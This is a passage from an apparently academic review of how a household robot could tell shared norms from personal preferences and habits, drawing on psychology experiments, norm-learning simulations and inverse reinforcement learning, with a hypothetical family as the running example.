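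Young children also enforce rules that nobody else holds. Wolf, Iva and colleagues (2026), in *Young children enforce self-created norms promiscuously*, asked 128 five-year-olds to devise a way of playing with a toy. When a new puppet played the "wrong" way, the children protested at similar rates whether they had devised the game with others or made it up and played it alone. Three-year-olds protested too, though less often. These experiments show that a person can scold someone in the language of rules when no shared rule exists, but not how often teenagers or adults do so.

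### Apologies, excuses and concealment

The reaction of the person who broke the pattern, if there is one, also shows what they think others expect. If Ben stops halfway across the carpet, looks down and says sorry before anyone has spoken, he probably believes that somebody minds. An apology from Dev after Ana has complained is much weaker evidence, because a polite guest will apologize for anything his host dislikes. Someone may also apologize for breaking a rule they think is silly, because showing guilt can earn them better treatment. According to Jensen and colleagues, even young children share more with wrongdoers who display guilt than with those who don't.

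Excuses can be more informative than apologies because they give reasons. Bicchieri suggests looking at how people justify a breach to tell whether a rule is social or moral for them. Someone who defends an unfair choice by saying that others are unfair too, or that nobody expected fairness on this occasion, was following the rule only if others did or expected it. Household versions include "Dad kept his shoes on yesterday" and "I was only getting my keys." Both assume that the act needs an excuse, which a departure from one's own preference would not.

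Concealment shows that the person expects a sanction, but not who would impose it. Caro may wipe away her footprints because the whole family would disapprove, or because Ana has a temper. Jensen and colleagues note that dogs anticipate punishment in a way that people mistake for guilt. The robot should therefore treat Caro's wiping as strong evidence that someone demands clean floors, but weak evidence that the whole household does.

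### Concern or enforcement?

Some remarks that sound like reprimands are only advice, like the suggestion to diet in Bicchieri's example. Ben might tell Dev to take off his wet shoes because the hall tiles are slippery, and he could use the same words to reprimand him. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example from traffic, where drivers honk both to admonish one another and to warn of danger.

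The speaker's next reaction often shows whether a remark was advice or enforcement. If Dev says he'll be careful and keeps his shoes on, an adviser will probably let the matter drop, while an enforcer may repeat the demand, sigh or become less friendly. The robot can also check who would be harmed. Advice should stop once the listener is no longer in danger, so if Ben says nothing when the tiles are dry, he was probably concerned for Dev's safety. If he still objects when the shoes are clean and dry and the floor is safe, concern for Dev no longer explains the objection.

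A third kind of remark is advice on avoiding a sanction. When Ben tells Dev, "You'd better take those off before Ana sees," he is trying to help Dev and may not care about the carpet himself. But the advice makes sense only if Ana is likely to object. The robot should therefore record a probable demand from Ana and none from Ben.

### Learning norms from sanctions

*Bayesian Inference of Social Norms* (2019) reports that there was still little research on how people infer norms, apart from a few simulations. The three methods described here learn norms from sanctions. Their designers tested them on software agents (programs that choose their own actions) rather than on families.

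Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (2016), credit an earlier method, based on data mining, to Savarimuthu and others. It starts from a sanction and searches the preceding events for the cause. If the cause is a forbidden act, the act will keep turning up shortly before sanctions. An omission is harder to find because it leaves no entry in the log, so the method compares episodes:

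1. It divides the log into episodes that ended in a sanction and episodes that didn't.
2. It looks for sequences of events that the sanctioned episodes have in common. Dev comes in, crosses the carpet and gets a reprimand, as Ben did last week.
3. It looks for the same sequences in the other episodes and notes any extra step. Ana also came in and crossed the carpet, but took off her shoes in between.
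4. It treats the extra step as a candidate obligation and asks another agent whether it really is one.

In a simulated restaurant, waiters sometimes scolded customers who left without tipping. Agents that looked back only one event before the scolding identified tipping as the only candidate norm in 5% of attempts, compared with 85% for agents that looked back five events. When the waiters stopped scolding for a while, all the agents dropped the norm, then picked it up again after the scolding resumed.

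Cranefield and colleagues replaced this search with probabilities, so that an agent could also learn from compliance. The agent compares each candidate norm with the hypothesis that there are no norms. It starts with odds of 1 to 2 for each candidate and updates them after every observation. Three numbers determine how strongly a sanction counts as evidence for a norm: the probability p_obs that somebody notices a breach, the probability p_sanc that they then sanction it, and the probability p_pun that somebody punishes an action for reasons of their own, whether or not it broke a norm.

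If the candidate norm is real and someone breaks it, the probability of a reprimand is p_pun + (1 − p_pun) × p_obs × p_sanc. If there are no norms, it is just p_pun. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio for a reprimand, and the same reasoning for silence gives a simpler result:

- reprimand: 1 + (1 − p_pun) × p_obs × p_sanc / p_pun
- silence: 1 − p_obs × p_sanc

The simulations set p_obs and p_sanc to 0.99 and p_pun to 0.01. With these values, one reprimand after a breach multiplies the odds of the norm by about 98, and one silence divides them by about 50. Families are less strict than this. With invented household values of 0.8 for p_obs, 0.3 for p_sanc and 0.05 for p_pun, a reprimand multiplies the odds by 5.6, and silence multiplies them by 0.76. If Ana scolds people about all sorts of things, so that p_pun is 0.2, her reprimand multiplies the odds by only about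 2.

The agents watched others move through a network of 35 points, where norms required or ruled out certain moves. After 20 observations, with violations at 1%, about 65% of the Bayesian agent's plans complied with the true norms, and it allowed itself about 96% of the plans those norms permitted. The data-mining method scored 45% and 5% on the same measures, because it inferred norms so readily that it ruled out nearly everything. When violations rose to 30%, the Bayesian agent scored 67% and 85%, and the data-mining method 5% and 1%. Cranefield and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may favour their method, since they wrote the test norms in its notation. Their agent was also cautious, obeying about 18 candidate norms at once. That might suit a robot when it is deciding how to behave, but not when it is deciding what to tell Dev.

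A more serious weakness in a home is that the model treats punishments for personal reasons as equally likely after any action. If Ana alone hates mud, she will complain only when people wear shoes on the carpet, just as she would if she were enforcing a norm. The model would count all those complaints as evidence of a norm. A household robot would need a separate hypothesis for each person's preferences and a record of who complained. As a step in this direction, Cranefield and colleagues suggest giving less weight to agents who often sanction others who have a good record.

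Vinitsky and colleagues simulated agents that had to learn from scratch what their group disapproved of. In one of their two games, 16 agents collected berries, which grew faster if most bushes were the same color. Half the agents preferred red berries and half preferred green, and each could zap others at short range. Whenever one agent was close enough to zap another, a zap counted as disapproval and anything else as approval. From these examples, a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, learned to predict whether the group would disapprove of an agent based on its appearance, which reflected what it had just done. Agents then received a small reward for zapping in line with the prediction and a penalty for zapping against it.

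Groups with this classifier were more likely to settle on one color and collected more reward than groups without it. Some of them settled on blue, so the classifier could learn and reinforce a rule that no agent preferred. In the other game, agents that learned only from the sanctions they saw themselves did better than agents with no classifier, but worse than those with access to every sanction. A household robot would have the same disadvantage, since it misses whatever happens in other rooms.

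Vinitsky and colleagues also had to stop training the classifier after a fixed period. When training continued, the group's reward rose early and then fell. They couldn't establish why, but possibly once agents stopped doing something, the classifier received no more examples of disapproval and lost what it had learned about that behavior. The restaurant agents lost their norm in a similar way, although there the breaches continued and only the scolding stopped. A well-established household norm may produce no reprimands for years because everyone follows it. The robot should therefore lower its confidence in a norm only when a breach goes unpunished, not merely when time passes without a reprimand.

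### What silence shows

The classifier treats every missed chance to zap as approval, which would be a mistake in a home. The formula from Cranefield and colleagues is better because it weights silence by how likely somebody was to notice the breach and react. If Dev crosses the carpet while everyone is in the kitchen, p_obs is 0, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the silence is not evidence. If Ben looks at Dev's shoes and goes on talking, p_obs is 1, and the ratio depends only on how likely he was to object. With a 0.3 chance that he would object to a guest, the ratio is 0.7.

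Silence is stronger evidence when Caro keeps her shoes on in front of both parents. If they would correct her 80% of the time under a norm that covers her, the ratio is 0.2, so one such silence cuts the odds that there is such a norm to a fifth of what they were. That figure shouldn't be applied to guests, because in the CBS News poll most people who took off their shoes at home didn't ask guests to do so. Repeated silences are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because Ana may have decided once that Dev is an exception, and her silence on five visits would then reflect that one decision.

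The robot also has to allow for reactions it can't perceive. When the psychologist Stanley Milgram sent students to cut into queues, people reacted very negatively in more than half the cases, with anything from dirty looks to shoves. So people often don't react strongly even when someone breaks a familiar rule, and a robot could easily miss a dirty look. If the robot notices only half of Ana and Ben's reactions to Caro, the ratio for an apparent silence rises from 0.2 to about 0.6.

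Some breaches are too small for people to object to. Bicchieri describes plotting approval against how much of something a person does, to show the range that others accept. People might approve of giving a beggar four to seven dollars, but find a smaller gift selfish and a larger one foolish. Similarly, Ana may accept someone taking three steps in shoes to fetch the keys, but not walking to the sofa. Her silence about the three steps helps the robot find the limit of the rule, but the robot shouldn't conclude that there is no rule.

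People may also keep quiet because of who broke the rule. Molho and colleagues found that people with more power were more likely to confront offenders, while those with less were more likely to gossip. *How norm violators rise and fall in the eyes of others* (2021) cites evidence that people who break norms can seem powerful and that bystanders may submit to powerful people. Caro's silence when her father forgets his shoes is therefore weak evidence that she doesn't mind. If the parents correct Caro but nobody corrects them, a robot that learned only from reprimands could also wrongly conclude that a rule for everyone applies only to children.

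People may react to a breach only after the offender has gone. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* (2026) classes gossip and exclusion as indirect punishments, which avoid contact with the offender and carry less risk of retaliation. Cranefield and colleagues assume that any sanction follows a breach immediately, so in their model Ana's silence in front of Dev would count as evidence against a norm. If she tells Ben after dinner that Dev walked mud across the whole carpet, the robot has to connect her remark with the earlier breach and stop counting her silence as evidence against the norm.

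## What do people's words and stated reasons show?

When Ana complains to Ben about the mud, the robot learns that the mud bothers her. Her wording may also show whom she expects to keep the carpet clean. "I can't stand mud in here" is about Ana, while "we don't wear shoes in here" is about the household. But people often choose their words carelessly, and they don't always know why they want something.

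### "I", "we" and the general "you"

Li and colleagues tested whether such differences in wording change what young children do. They asked 104 children aged three and a half to help set up a pretend tea party. For each of four items (a plate, a cup, a tea and a snack), the child first pointed to the option they felt like using. Someone at another tea party then appeared on a laptop, turned down three options and chose one of the less appealing ones, such as vegetables for the snack. Half the children saw a woman and half saw a six-year-old girl. She presented two of her choices as norms, saying of tea parties at Duke that "we always use this kind of snack", for example. She presented the other two as preferences, saying that for her own party today "I feel like using this snack". She never said "should" or "must".

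Children conformed when they gave up their own choice for the speaker's. On average, they did this 0.56 times out of two after the norm wording and 0.37 times after the preference wording. Only the rate after the norm wording was higher than chance. The woman and the girl did not differ significantly in their influence, though Li and colleagues say their sample was too small to rule out a difference.

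Children conformed only 28% of the time after hearing "we always" and about 19% of the time after hearing a preference. Both rates are low, but conforming meant giving up something they wanted, and the score also counted 21 trials as non-conforming because the child had wanted the speaker's item from the start. The low rates therefore don't show that the children missed the difference between a norm and a preference. Similarly, if Dev hears "we always take our shoes off" and keeps his on, he may still have understood that it was a rule.

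The gap of about one trial in ten also reflects several changes made together. The norm wording replaced "I" with "we", "today" with "always" and "this snack" with "this kind of snack", and it mentioned the group. Li and colleagues can't tell which of these changes mattered. A robot that hears only "we" should probably treat it as weaker evidence of a norm than the whole sentence.

English speakers can also use "you" to mean people in general, as in "you put them here". In Orvell's *Linguistic Shifts* (2019), 102 adults imagined a foreign land where two people used the same unfamiliar object differently. For example, one said "You look through a snegg" and the other said "I blow through a snegg". Participants picked the "you" version as the right one in 57.6% of trials, where chance would give 50%. In another experiment, 96 adults read about customs on an imaginary planet and rated their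 confidence that each was the right way to do things there. The average was 4.43 out of 7 for customs described with "you" and 4.07 for those described with "I". Orvell, Elli and colleagues found in *Learning the rules of the game* (2022) that children aged four to nine tended to treat actions described with "you" or "we" as more correct than those described with "I".

These experiments show how listeners interpret the words, but the robot needs evidence of how speakers choose them. In *That's how “you” do it*, Orvell, Kross and Gelman asked 132 children, aged three to ten, questions such as "What do you do with bikes?" and "What do you like to do with bikes?" The children said "you" more often when asked about what people do, and "I" more often when asked about what they liked. Parents' conversations with children aged two to four showed the same pattern.

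*How Spanish speakers express norms using generic person markers* (Salvador, Orvell and colleagues, 2022) gives figures that can be used to estimate how strongly a general "you" suggests a norm. The researchers asked Spanish speakers to explain life on Earth to an alien. They told some to cover what one should do and others what people like, but asked everyone the same questions, such as how you celebrate a birthday. In the first experiment, about 16% of answers about norms and 7% of answers about preferences used a general form, such as "you", "one" or the Spanish impersonal "se". When the questions left out the pronoun, as Spanish allows, the figures rose to 55% and 38%. Dividing each pair gives rough likelihood ratios of 2.3 and 1.4 in favour of a norm. If family conversation is similar, one general "you" from Ana should increase the odds of a norm, but not by much.

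The robot may also mistake a general "you" for an order. In another experiment by Salvador and colleagues, 38% of the people who read statements with the informal Spanish "you" thought it meant only themselves. This group preferred the behaviour described with "you" in 37.5% of trials, compared with 67% for people who read it as general. People often speak to robots to give them instructions, so "you put them here" may be telling the robot where to put the plates. The robot can make the meaning clearer by asking a question with "you", because listeners normally take a "you" in the answer as general, as Orvell notes. If the robot asks Ben, "Where do you put wet shoes?", he can answer "You leave them on the rack" or "I leave mine on the rack", and his choice of pronoun is a small piece of evidence about whether this is a shared norm or his own habit.

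The robot also has to work out who Ana means by "we", which could be all three residents, only herself and Ben, or everyone present, including Dev. Children faced the same problem in *Effects of group entitativity on young English-speaking children's interpretation of inclusive We* (Vasil, Capoot and Tomasello, 2024). A partner said "we can color!", and the children had to decide how many of their three partners to give markers to. The robot should treat "we" as evidence that a rule is shared, but it needs other evidence to tell who shares it.

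### Reasons people give

The robot can learn more from a stated reason than from a pronoun. Social domain theory, which the psychologist Elliot Turiel developed and Larry Nucci and Judith Smetana extended, sorts rules by the reasons people give for them. Moral reasons concern harm or fairness, as when Ben says it isn't fair to muddy a carpet he has just cleaned. Conventional reasons concern a shared practice or authority ("That's how we do it here", "Mum says so"). Prudential reasons concern the safety or comfort of the person acting, as when someone warns that Dev might slip. People give personal reasons when they consider the matter the individual's own business.

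Permission can suspend a conventional rule but not a moral one. According to *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction*, three-year-olds consider hitting wrong even if parents or teachers allow it. But children think it is fine to call a teacher by their first name if the teacher agrees. If Ana and Ben gave a conventional reason for the shoe rule, that would suggest either of them could exempt Dev. If they said that hard soles wake the baby downstairs, that reason would apply to Dev as much as to them, even if they gave permission.

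Komolova and Wainryb explain in *What I want and what you want* that people see personal matters as harmless to others and think it wrong for anyone else to interfere. They add that two people's legitimate preferences can still conflict. If Ben likes the radio on at breakfast and Caro likes silence, neither needs to think the other is breaking a rule, though they may eventually make a rule about it.

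Parents and adolescents in the United States agree that parents may regulate moral, conventional and prudential matters and that adolescents should have some control over personal ones, according to *High school and university students' reasoning about decision-making autonomy and parental authority* (2025). They often disagree about which category a particular matter belongs to. In Appelman's *Teen Angst?*, Smetana says she had expected teenagers to defend their messy rooms by appealing to what their friends did, but they made claims about themselves: "My room is my business; if you don't like it, shut the door." Parents answered that it was not the child's business, because they were responsible for the child.

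Adolescents can also know their parents' reasons without accepting them. Smetana interviewed family members individually about their actual conflicts and asked each to argue both their own side and the other person's. Adolescents understood their parents' conventional reasons but rejected them and argued from personal choice. If the robot asks Caro why her room has to be tidy, she may explain Ana's view accurately and disagree with all of it, so the robot would also need to ask whether she agrees.

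The robot also can't rely on a fixed list of personal and conventional matters. In *Are Social Cognitive Domains "Real"?*, Darling, Luo and colleagues (2025) asked college students to sort 64 issues that parents and doctors make rules about into six categories, including one for what makes a family run smoothly. Of the issues that most students called conventional, they agreed most about addressing adults by their titles and clearly disagreed about having friends whom adults disapprove of. Many issues fit several categories. Darling and colleagues don't yet know whether this is because students disagree with one another or because each student sees several sides to an issue. Categories also change with age. People normally treat health as a prudential matter for children but a personal one for adults. As Caro grows up, she may come to see her bedtime as a personal matter long before her parents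 do.

### Questions a robot could ask

Bicchieri's *Measuring Social Norms* shows how to find out whether people's behaviour depends on what others do and think. Her survey questions ask respondents to imagine four situations, one for each combination of whether others follow a practice and whether others think people should follow it. She describes communities in percentages, but a robot would do better to name people, for example by asking, "If Ana and Caro kept their shoes on, would you?"

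Two of the situations are enough to distinguish the patterns she defines. In the first, others still comply but nobody minds if the person doesn't. In the second, others have stopped complying and nobody minds if the person does too. If the person says they would still comply in both, that suggests a custom. Complying only in the first suggests a descriptive norm, and complying in neither suggests a social norm.

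In one of the remaining situations, which is common in families, Ana and Ben might walk around in their shoes but tell Caro to take hers off. Bicchieri says that when what others do conflicts with what they seem to approve of, people mostly follow what others do, partly because they rarely get punished for something everyone does. Caro would probably start keeping her shoes on too.

These questions show why Ben takes off his own shoes, but not what he demands of other people. To learn that, the robot needs to ask about someone breaking the rule. Bicchieri asks respondents what would happen if people found out that someone was doing the disapproved thing. Social domain researchers also ask whether someone can change the rule by saying so. Ben's answers in the table are imagined.

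| Question to Ben | One answer and what it suggests | Another answer and what it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| If the others took their shoes off but nobody minded, would you? | "No, I'd leave mine on": he is following a household norm | "Yes": he has some other reason |
| And if they had stopped as well? | "No, I only did it because they did": a descriptive norm | "Yes, I like wearing socks": a custom or his own preference |
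| What would happen if Dev kept his on? | "We'd all be annoyed": a household norm that covers guests | "Ana would be annoyed, but I wouldn't": probably Ana's preference |
| If Ana said shoes were fine, would they be? | "Yes, it's up to her": a convention she controls, or her preference | "No, they'd wake the baby downstairs": a moral reason |

Asking whether Dev "should" take off his shoes is not enough, because a yes may only be advice about the slippery tiles. People also find it hard to imagine circumstances that have never occurred. Bicchieri therefore suggests short stories about someone else, which are easier to understand and let people answer from a distance. Caro might find it easier to say what a girl in another family would do if her parents stopped caring about shoes than what she would do herself. But the robot may then learn more about how Caro imagines other families than about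 her own.

The residents may also hide their views from one another. In villages, Bicchieri protects respondents by having them secretly choose a number from one to six and roll a die. If they roll their number, they answer yes whatever the truth is, and otherwise they answer honestly. Nobody can tell whether an individual yes is honest, but in a survey of 600 people the researcher can expect about 100 forced yeses and allow for them. The method works poorly with three residents. Even if none of them secretly finds the shoe rule pointless, the chance that at least one says yes is 1 − (5/6)³, or about 42%. The robot would do better to ask each person privately and not share the answers.

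### Rewarding people for matching others

The economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber published a method in 2013 that encourages people to report a shared standard instead of their own opinion. Respondents read about a situation and rate how socially appropriate each possible action is. They earn money if their rating matches the one most others in the group gave. Someone who thinks a rule is silly but expects the others to support it is therefore more likely to earn the money by rating a breach as inappropriate.

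Bašić and Verrina (2020), in *Personal norms — and not only social norms — shape economic behavior*, adapted this method by asking people to rate actions in four economic games twice, once according to society's opinion and once according to their own. About four weeks later, the same people played the games in a laboratory. Both ratings helped predict what they did, and a model that included both usually predicted better than one that included only one. When other people could scrutinise their choices, participants on average gave more weight to what they thought society found appropriate, but no less weight to their own standards.

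A household robot should therefore ask people what they think and what they believe the others think. Bašić and Verrina distinguish a person's own standard of right and wrong from their preferences. Ben may sincerely believe that people should take off their shoes indoors and still want to keep his on when he is tired.

The matching method works less well with three residents, partly because they could all agree by chance. If each person chose between "appropriate" and "inappropriate" at random, all three would agree one time in four. With a four-point scale, they would agree one time in sixteen. Unanimous answers are therefore at most 4 or 16 times as likely under a real norm as under random choice. The residents could also agree on their answers beforehand, which strangers in separate laboratory booths can't do.

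A more serious problem is that the residents know one another's preferences. If Ben and Caro both know that Ana hates mud, they may rate Dev's shoes as inappropriate just to match her rating. All three would earn the reward, and the robot would record a household norm even though only Ana cared.

The robot could instead ask each of the three residents for their own view and a guess about each of the other two. It can then check each guess against the answer of the person it concerns. If everyone says that only Ana minds, the demand is hers alone. If each resident says "I don't mind, but the other two do", they are all keeping a rule that none of them wants. The robot can offer a small reward for correct guesses, such as choosing the film that evening. It can reward only the guesses because, as Bicchieri points out, there is no way to check whether people have reported their own normative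 beliefs honestly.

### When the words mislead

A parent may state a personal taste as a rule. Ana may say "we don't leave mugs in the sink" when she is the only one who avoids it. The strength of her "we" as evidence of a shared norm depends on how she usually talks. Suppose, with invented figures, that she says "we" in 90% of her remarks about household norms but also in 60% of her remarks about her own tastes. Her "we" then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 in favor of a norm. If Ben says "we" in 80% of his remarks about norms and 10% of those about his tastes, the ratio for him is 8. The robot would need enough clear cases from each speaker to estimate these rates, and in its first weeks it should assume that both talk more like Ana.

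People can also describe a rule as if it were someone's taste. In *Flirting with resistance*, a 13-year-old girl says she went on the computer without asking her mother, who "doesn't usually like it when I do that". The researchers treat this as a disagreement over a computer rule. A robot that relied on the word "like" would record a preference and miss that the girl was supposed to ask permission.

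Reasons can be unreliable too, because people may think of them only after deciding what they want. Smetana advises parents not to argue about small things such as messy rooms, but admits to Appelman that she finds her younger son's room hard to bear. She tells him to clean it "for health reasons, or whatever", and says she sometimes can't believe what she has just said. A robot listening to her would hear a prudential reason, although she seems mainly to dislike the mess.

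The robot can test a stated reason by checking what else the reason would apply to. If Ana says shoes bring in germs, the same reason should apply to the wheels of Ben's bicycle. If she lets him push the bicycle across the carpet every evening, germs are probably not her main concern. But the robot shouldn't discard her rule about shoes, because her demand may be real even if her explanation is poor.

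Commands to the robot are especially hard to interpret. When Ana says "Don't put the knives there", she leaves the scope of her demand open. She may mean only the robot or everyone, only today or always, this drawer or any low drawer, and these knives or anything sharp, which makes 16 possible interpretations. A reason would rule out many of them. "My nephew is coming this afternoon" suggests that everyone should keep sharp things out of low drawers for the day, while "I can never find them there" suggests a lasting preference about where Ana's knives go.

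If Ana gives no reason, the robot can ask for one if the answer is worth the interruption, or it can watch what happens next. If Ben puts a knife in the same drawer in front of Ana and she says nothing, she may have meant her request only for the robot. Until it knows more, the robot can keep sharp things out of low drawers without telling Ben that he has to do the same. This satisfies every interpretation of what she said.

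### Who has the standing to make a rule?

As with Caro's desk, a demand becomes a household norm only if the others accept it, which depends partly on whether they think the person was entitled to make it. Dev can tell the robot not to open his bag, but he can't make a rule about shoes in the hall, as Ana and Ben can. If Caro announced that nobody could use the kitchen before noon, her parents would probably ignore her.

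People's replies often show whether they dispute a rule or the right to make it. If Ana tells her daughter Caro to tidy her room every day and Caro says "Once a week is enough", Caro accepts that her mother has some say. If she answers "It's my room", she denies that. Disobedience alone doesn't show that a teenager rejects a parent's authority. Appelman reports that teenagers generally accept their parents' authority over matters such as hitting and illegal drugs, whether or not they obey. Teenagers' willingness to tell their parents about a matter may be a better sign of whether they accept their parents' authority over it. Darling and colleagues cite research in which adolescents and young adults were more likely to tell their parents about matters they thought their parents had the authority to regulate.

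Standing can also come from being the person the robot addresses, not just from being a parent. *Our business, not the robot's* describes families discussing what a home robot called Haru should do in imagined situations. Children adopted their parents' view more often than the reverse. But when one family considered whether Haru should suggest advertisements to the parents in their bedroom, the son told his father to decide "because you are the one being told this". By the same reasoning, Caro should have a say in whether the robot wakes her for school, even if Ana and Ben set the time.

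How much a teenager gets to decide also differs between families. Smetana says that all adolescents claim some matters as personal, but that cultures differ in how much they allow. The robot therefore can't assume that Caro has the final say over her room just because most teenagers would say so, or that her parents do. If Ana and Ben insist on a tidy room and Caro says it is none of their business, the robot should record both the demand and her rejection of it. It would then expect Ana to complain about clothes on the floor, and Caro to object if the robot picked them up.

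## How can a robot tell a habit from something a person wants?

Most evenings, Ana comes home and leaves her keys on the stove. Nobody else does this and nobody has ever asked her to, so it probably isn't a household norm. But the robot still can't tell whether she wants the keys there. If she does, it should leave them alone, but if she puts them there only out of habit, she might be glad to find them somewhere else.

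Psychologists distinguish habits from goal-directed actions, which depend on what the person expects to achieve and how much they want it now. Habits depend on cues, such as a place, another person or the preceding action, as Wood and Rünger explain in *Psychology of Habit* (2016). A robot can't identify a habit from repetition alone, because people also repeat things they want every time.

In a study that Wood and Rünger describe, people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the movies ate more of it in a cinema than people with a weak habit, even when it was stale and they disliked it. In a campus meeting room, where they watched music videos, people with the same strong habit ate little of the stale popcorn. A robot that had watched them only in the cinema would have mistaken their habit for a preference.

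### The devaluation test

The standard laboratory test for habits makes an outcome less attractive and checks whether the action continues. de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, describe how it works with rats:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Some rats get moderate training and others get a great deal.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenters devalue the food, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the food with nausea.
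3. The rat returns to the lever. No pellets arrive during the test, so it can't learn anything new from the results of pressing.
4. The experimenters count the presses. A rat that has stopped wanting the pellets and presses less is acting for the outcome, while one that keeps pressing is acting out of habit.

Extensively trained rats keep pressing for food that has been devalued, whereas moderately trained rats press less. Researchers have struggled to reproduce this result in people. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues reported that after people ate their fill of a snack, those who had pressed keys for it over three days kept pressing more than those who had trained for one day. De Wit and colleagues tried to produce habits through extra training in five experiments and failed in all of them. In one, the three-day group had pressed about 11,400 times on average and the one-day group about 2,100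 times, yet both groups were equally sensitive to the devaluation.

De Wit and colleagues don't conclude that people lack habits, because more training might have produced a habit, and healthy adults may be able to override one in a quiet laboratory. They also point out that the test can't distinguish a strong habit from weak control over one's actions, since either would make a person keep pressing.

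Two later replications also found that extra training made no difference. But most of their participants had not adjusted their pressing at all, and the researchers suggested that one day had been enough to form a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these people still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They used money instead, so that pressing for the devalued outcome meant a loss. Of 107 students, 71 clearly adjusted, and most of the others did so a little. Those who adjusted least tended to rate the devalued outcome as more pleasant, as did those in the two replications. The correlations were modest, between 0.20 and 0.32, so still wanting the outcome probably explains only part of why people kept pressing.

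A household robot could easily make the same mistake. Before it concludes that Ana is acting out of habit, it needs evidence that she no longer values the outcome, not just that the outcome seems pointless to the robot.

Time pressure can expose a habit that people otherwise suppress. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* describes an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues in which people spent four days learning which key to press for each of four images, then had to swap two of the keys. When they had to answer very quickly, they pressed the old keys more often than people who had practised only briefly. With more than 600 milliseconds to respond, the two groups did not differ. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) trained people for six days and found that time pressure brought out old responses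 when people had to switch to a different response, but not when they had to withhold a response because its outcome had lost its value. Ana may therefore reveal some of her habits when she is in a hurry, but the robot shouldn't expect to see them all.

### How habits form and break

Habits are common enough that the robot should always consider them. Wood and Rünger cite research in which people recorded every hour what they were doing. About 43% of the recorded actions were ones they performed almost daily and usually in the same context. In another study, people repeated a simple healthy behaviour, such as a walk after dinner, in the same context until they did it without thinking. This took between 18 and 254 days. The robot therefore can't identify a habit by a fixed number of repetitions, and the two observations that *LUDIUS* requires for a routine are almost no evidence of whether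 an action is a habit.

People also seem less likely to form a habit when a task requires planning or deliberate choice, even if they repeat it often. Where Ana drops her keys is more likely to be a habit than what she cooks, because she has to think about what to cook every evening.

Deciding to stop a habit has little effect. Wood and Rünger report an analysis of 47 studies that successfully changed people's intentions. Their behaviour then changed for occasional actions, such as enrolling in a course, but not for actions they could repeat often enough to form a habit, such as wearing a seat belt. Removing the habit's cue works better, and starting a new job or moving home often does this unintentionally. The association between cue and habit may survive, though, and returning to the old surroundings can bring the habit back.

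### Why a preference learner misreads the keys

Inverse reinforcement learning methods use a person's actions to infer a reward function, which scores how much the person values each outcome. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), the usual models assume that people act optimally for their preferences, apart from some noise. In a common version, the probability of an action a is proportional to exp(αU(a)), where U(a) is the action's value to the person and α is how consistently they choose the better option.

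Suppose Ana leaves her keys on the stove on 27 evenings out of 30 and on a hook by the front door on the other three. The odds are 9 to 1, so the model sets α(U_stove − U_hook) to the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2. In the model, this means she prefers the stove, and more evenings like these would only strengthen that inference. The three evenings with the hook count as noise, although they may be the only ones on which she thought about where to put her keys.

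*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wants to quit. A model can predict that person's behaviour well and still be wrong about what they value. Evans and colleagues therefore include systematic errors in the model, such as false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, and estimate them together with the preferences. Hyperbolic discounting is a form of impatience that can be calculated by dividing the value of a reward d days away by 1 + d. $110 tomorrow is then worth only $55 now, so a person takes $100 today instead. But $110 in 31 days is worth slightly more than $100 in 30 days, so the same person plans to wait for the $110, then changes their mind when the thirtieth day comes.

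In one simulation by Evans and colleagues, someone eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A model that leaves out impatience infers that this person prefers doughnuts. But on the café trip, the person took a longer route that did not pass a doughnut shop, which makes sense for someone who expects to give in to temptation. Their model gave a 0.59 probability that the person preferred the café, and 54% of 50 human judges also thought so. Both figures are close to even, as they should be with only three meals as evidence.

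Ana's keys need a different correction, because she is not giving in to temptation when she puts them on the stove. Researchers do disagree about how separate the two are. *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits* argues that the appeal of an immediate reward helps keep even well-established bad habits going, against psychologists who distinguish habits from temptations. But a key on a stove offers little immediate reward. For cases like this, a designer could add a habit term:

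P(a) ∝ exp(αU(a) + h·c(a))

Here c(a) is 1 if a is the practised response to a cue that is present and 0 otherwise, and h is the strength of the habit. Ana's thirty evenings now show only that α(U_stove − U_hook) + h is about 2.2. She might prefer the stove by 2.2 and have no habit, or prefer the hook by 2 and have a habit of strength 4.2. The robot can't tell which is true by watching more evenings of the same kind. This ambiguity affects the whole field. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, calls the problem ill-posed because many reward settings fit the same behaviour. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) says that researchers can relax some assumptions about people's rationality, but that the problem becomes impossible to solve in full generality.

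The robot can learn more by observing Ana without the cue. Suppose builders block the front hall for ten days, so she comes in through the garden door, and she hangs her keys on the hook eight times and leaves them on the stove twice. If the new route removes the cue completely, h drops out, and α(U_stove − U_hook) is the logarithm of 2/8, or about −1.4. She prefers the hook, and the strength of her habit is about 3.6. These conclusions also assume that neither place has become more convenient. If the garden door opens right next to the hook, she may be using the hook only to save a few steps.

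### What the robot can watch for

Suppose the stove was broken until March and served as a shelf. It has since been fixed, but Ana still puts her keys there, even though it's a nuisance when they get hot. The table lists signs that this is a habit, and another possible explanation for each.

| What the robot sees | Why it suggests a habit | What else might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Ana still uses the stove now that it gets hot | The action has outlived its purpose | She knows nobody will cook tonight |
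| The family moves the bench where she puts her bag, and her keys end up elsewhere | The cue has gone | The stove is now out of her way |
| She puts the keys down, says "not there" and hangs them up | She acted before she thought | She has just noticed that Ben is about to cook |
| The robot hangs them up, and she takes them from the hook next morning without comment | She doesn't miss the old outcome | She has a mild preference but can't be bothered to object |
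| She uses the stove when she is on the phone and the hook when she isn't | Distraction makes habits more likely | The stove is easier to reach with one hand |

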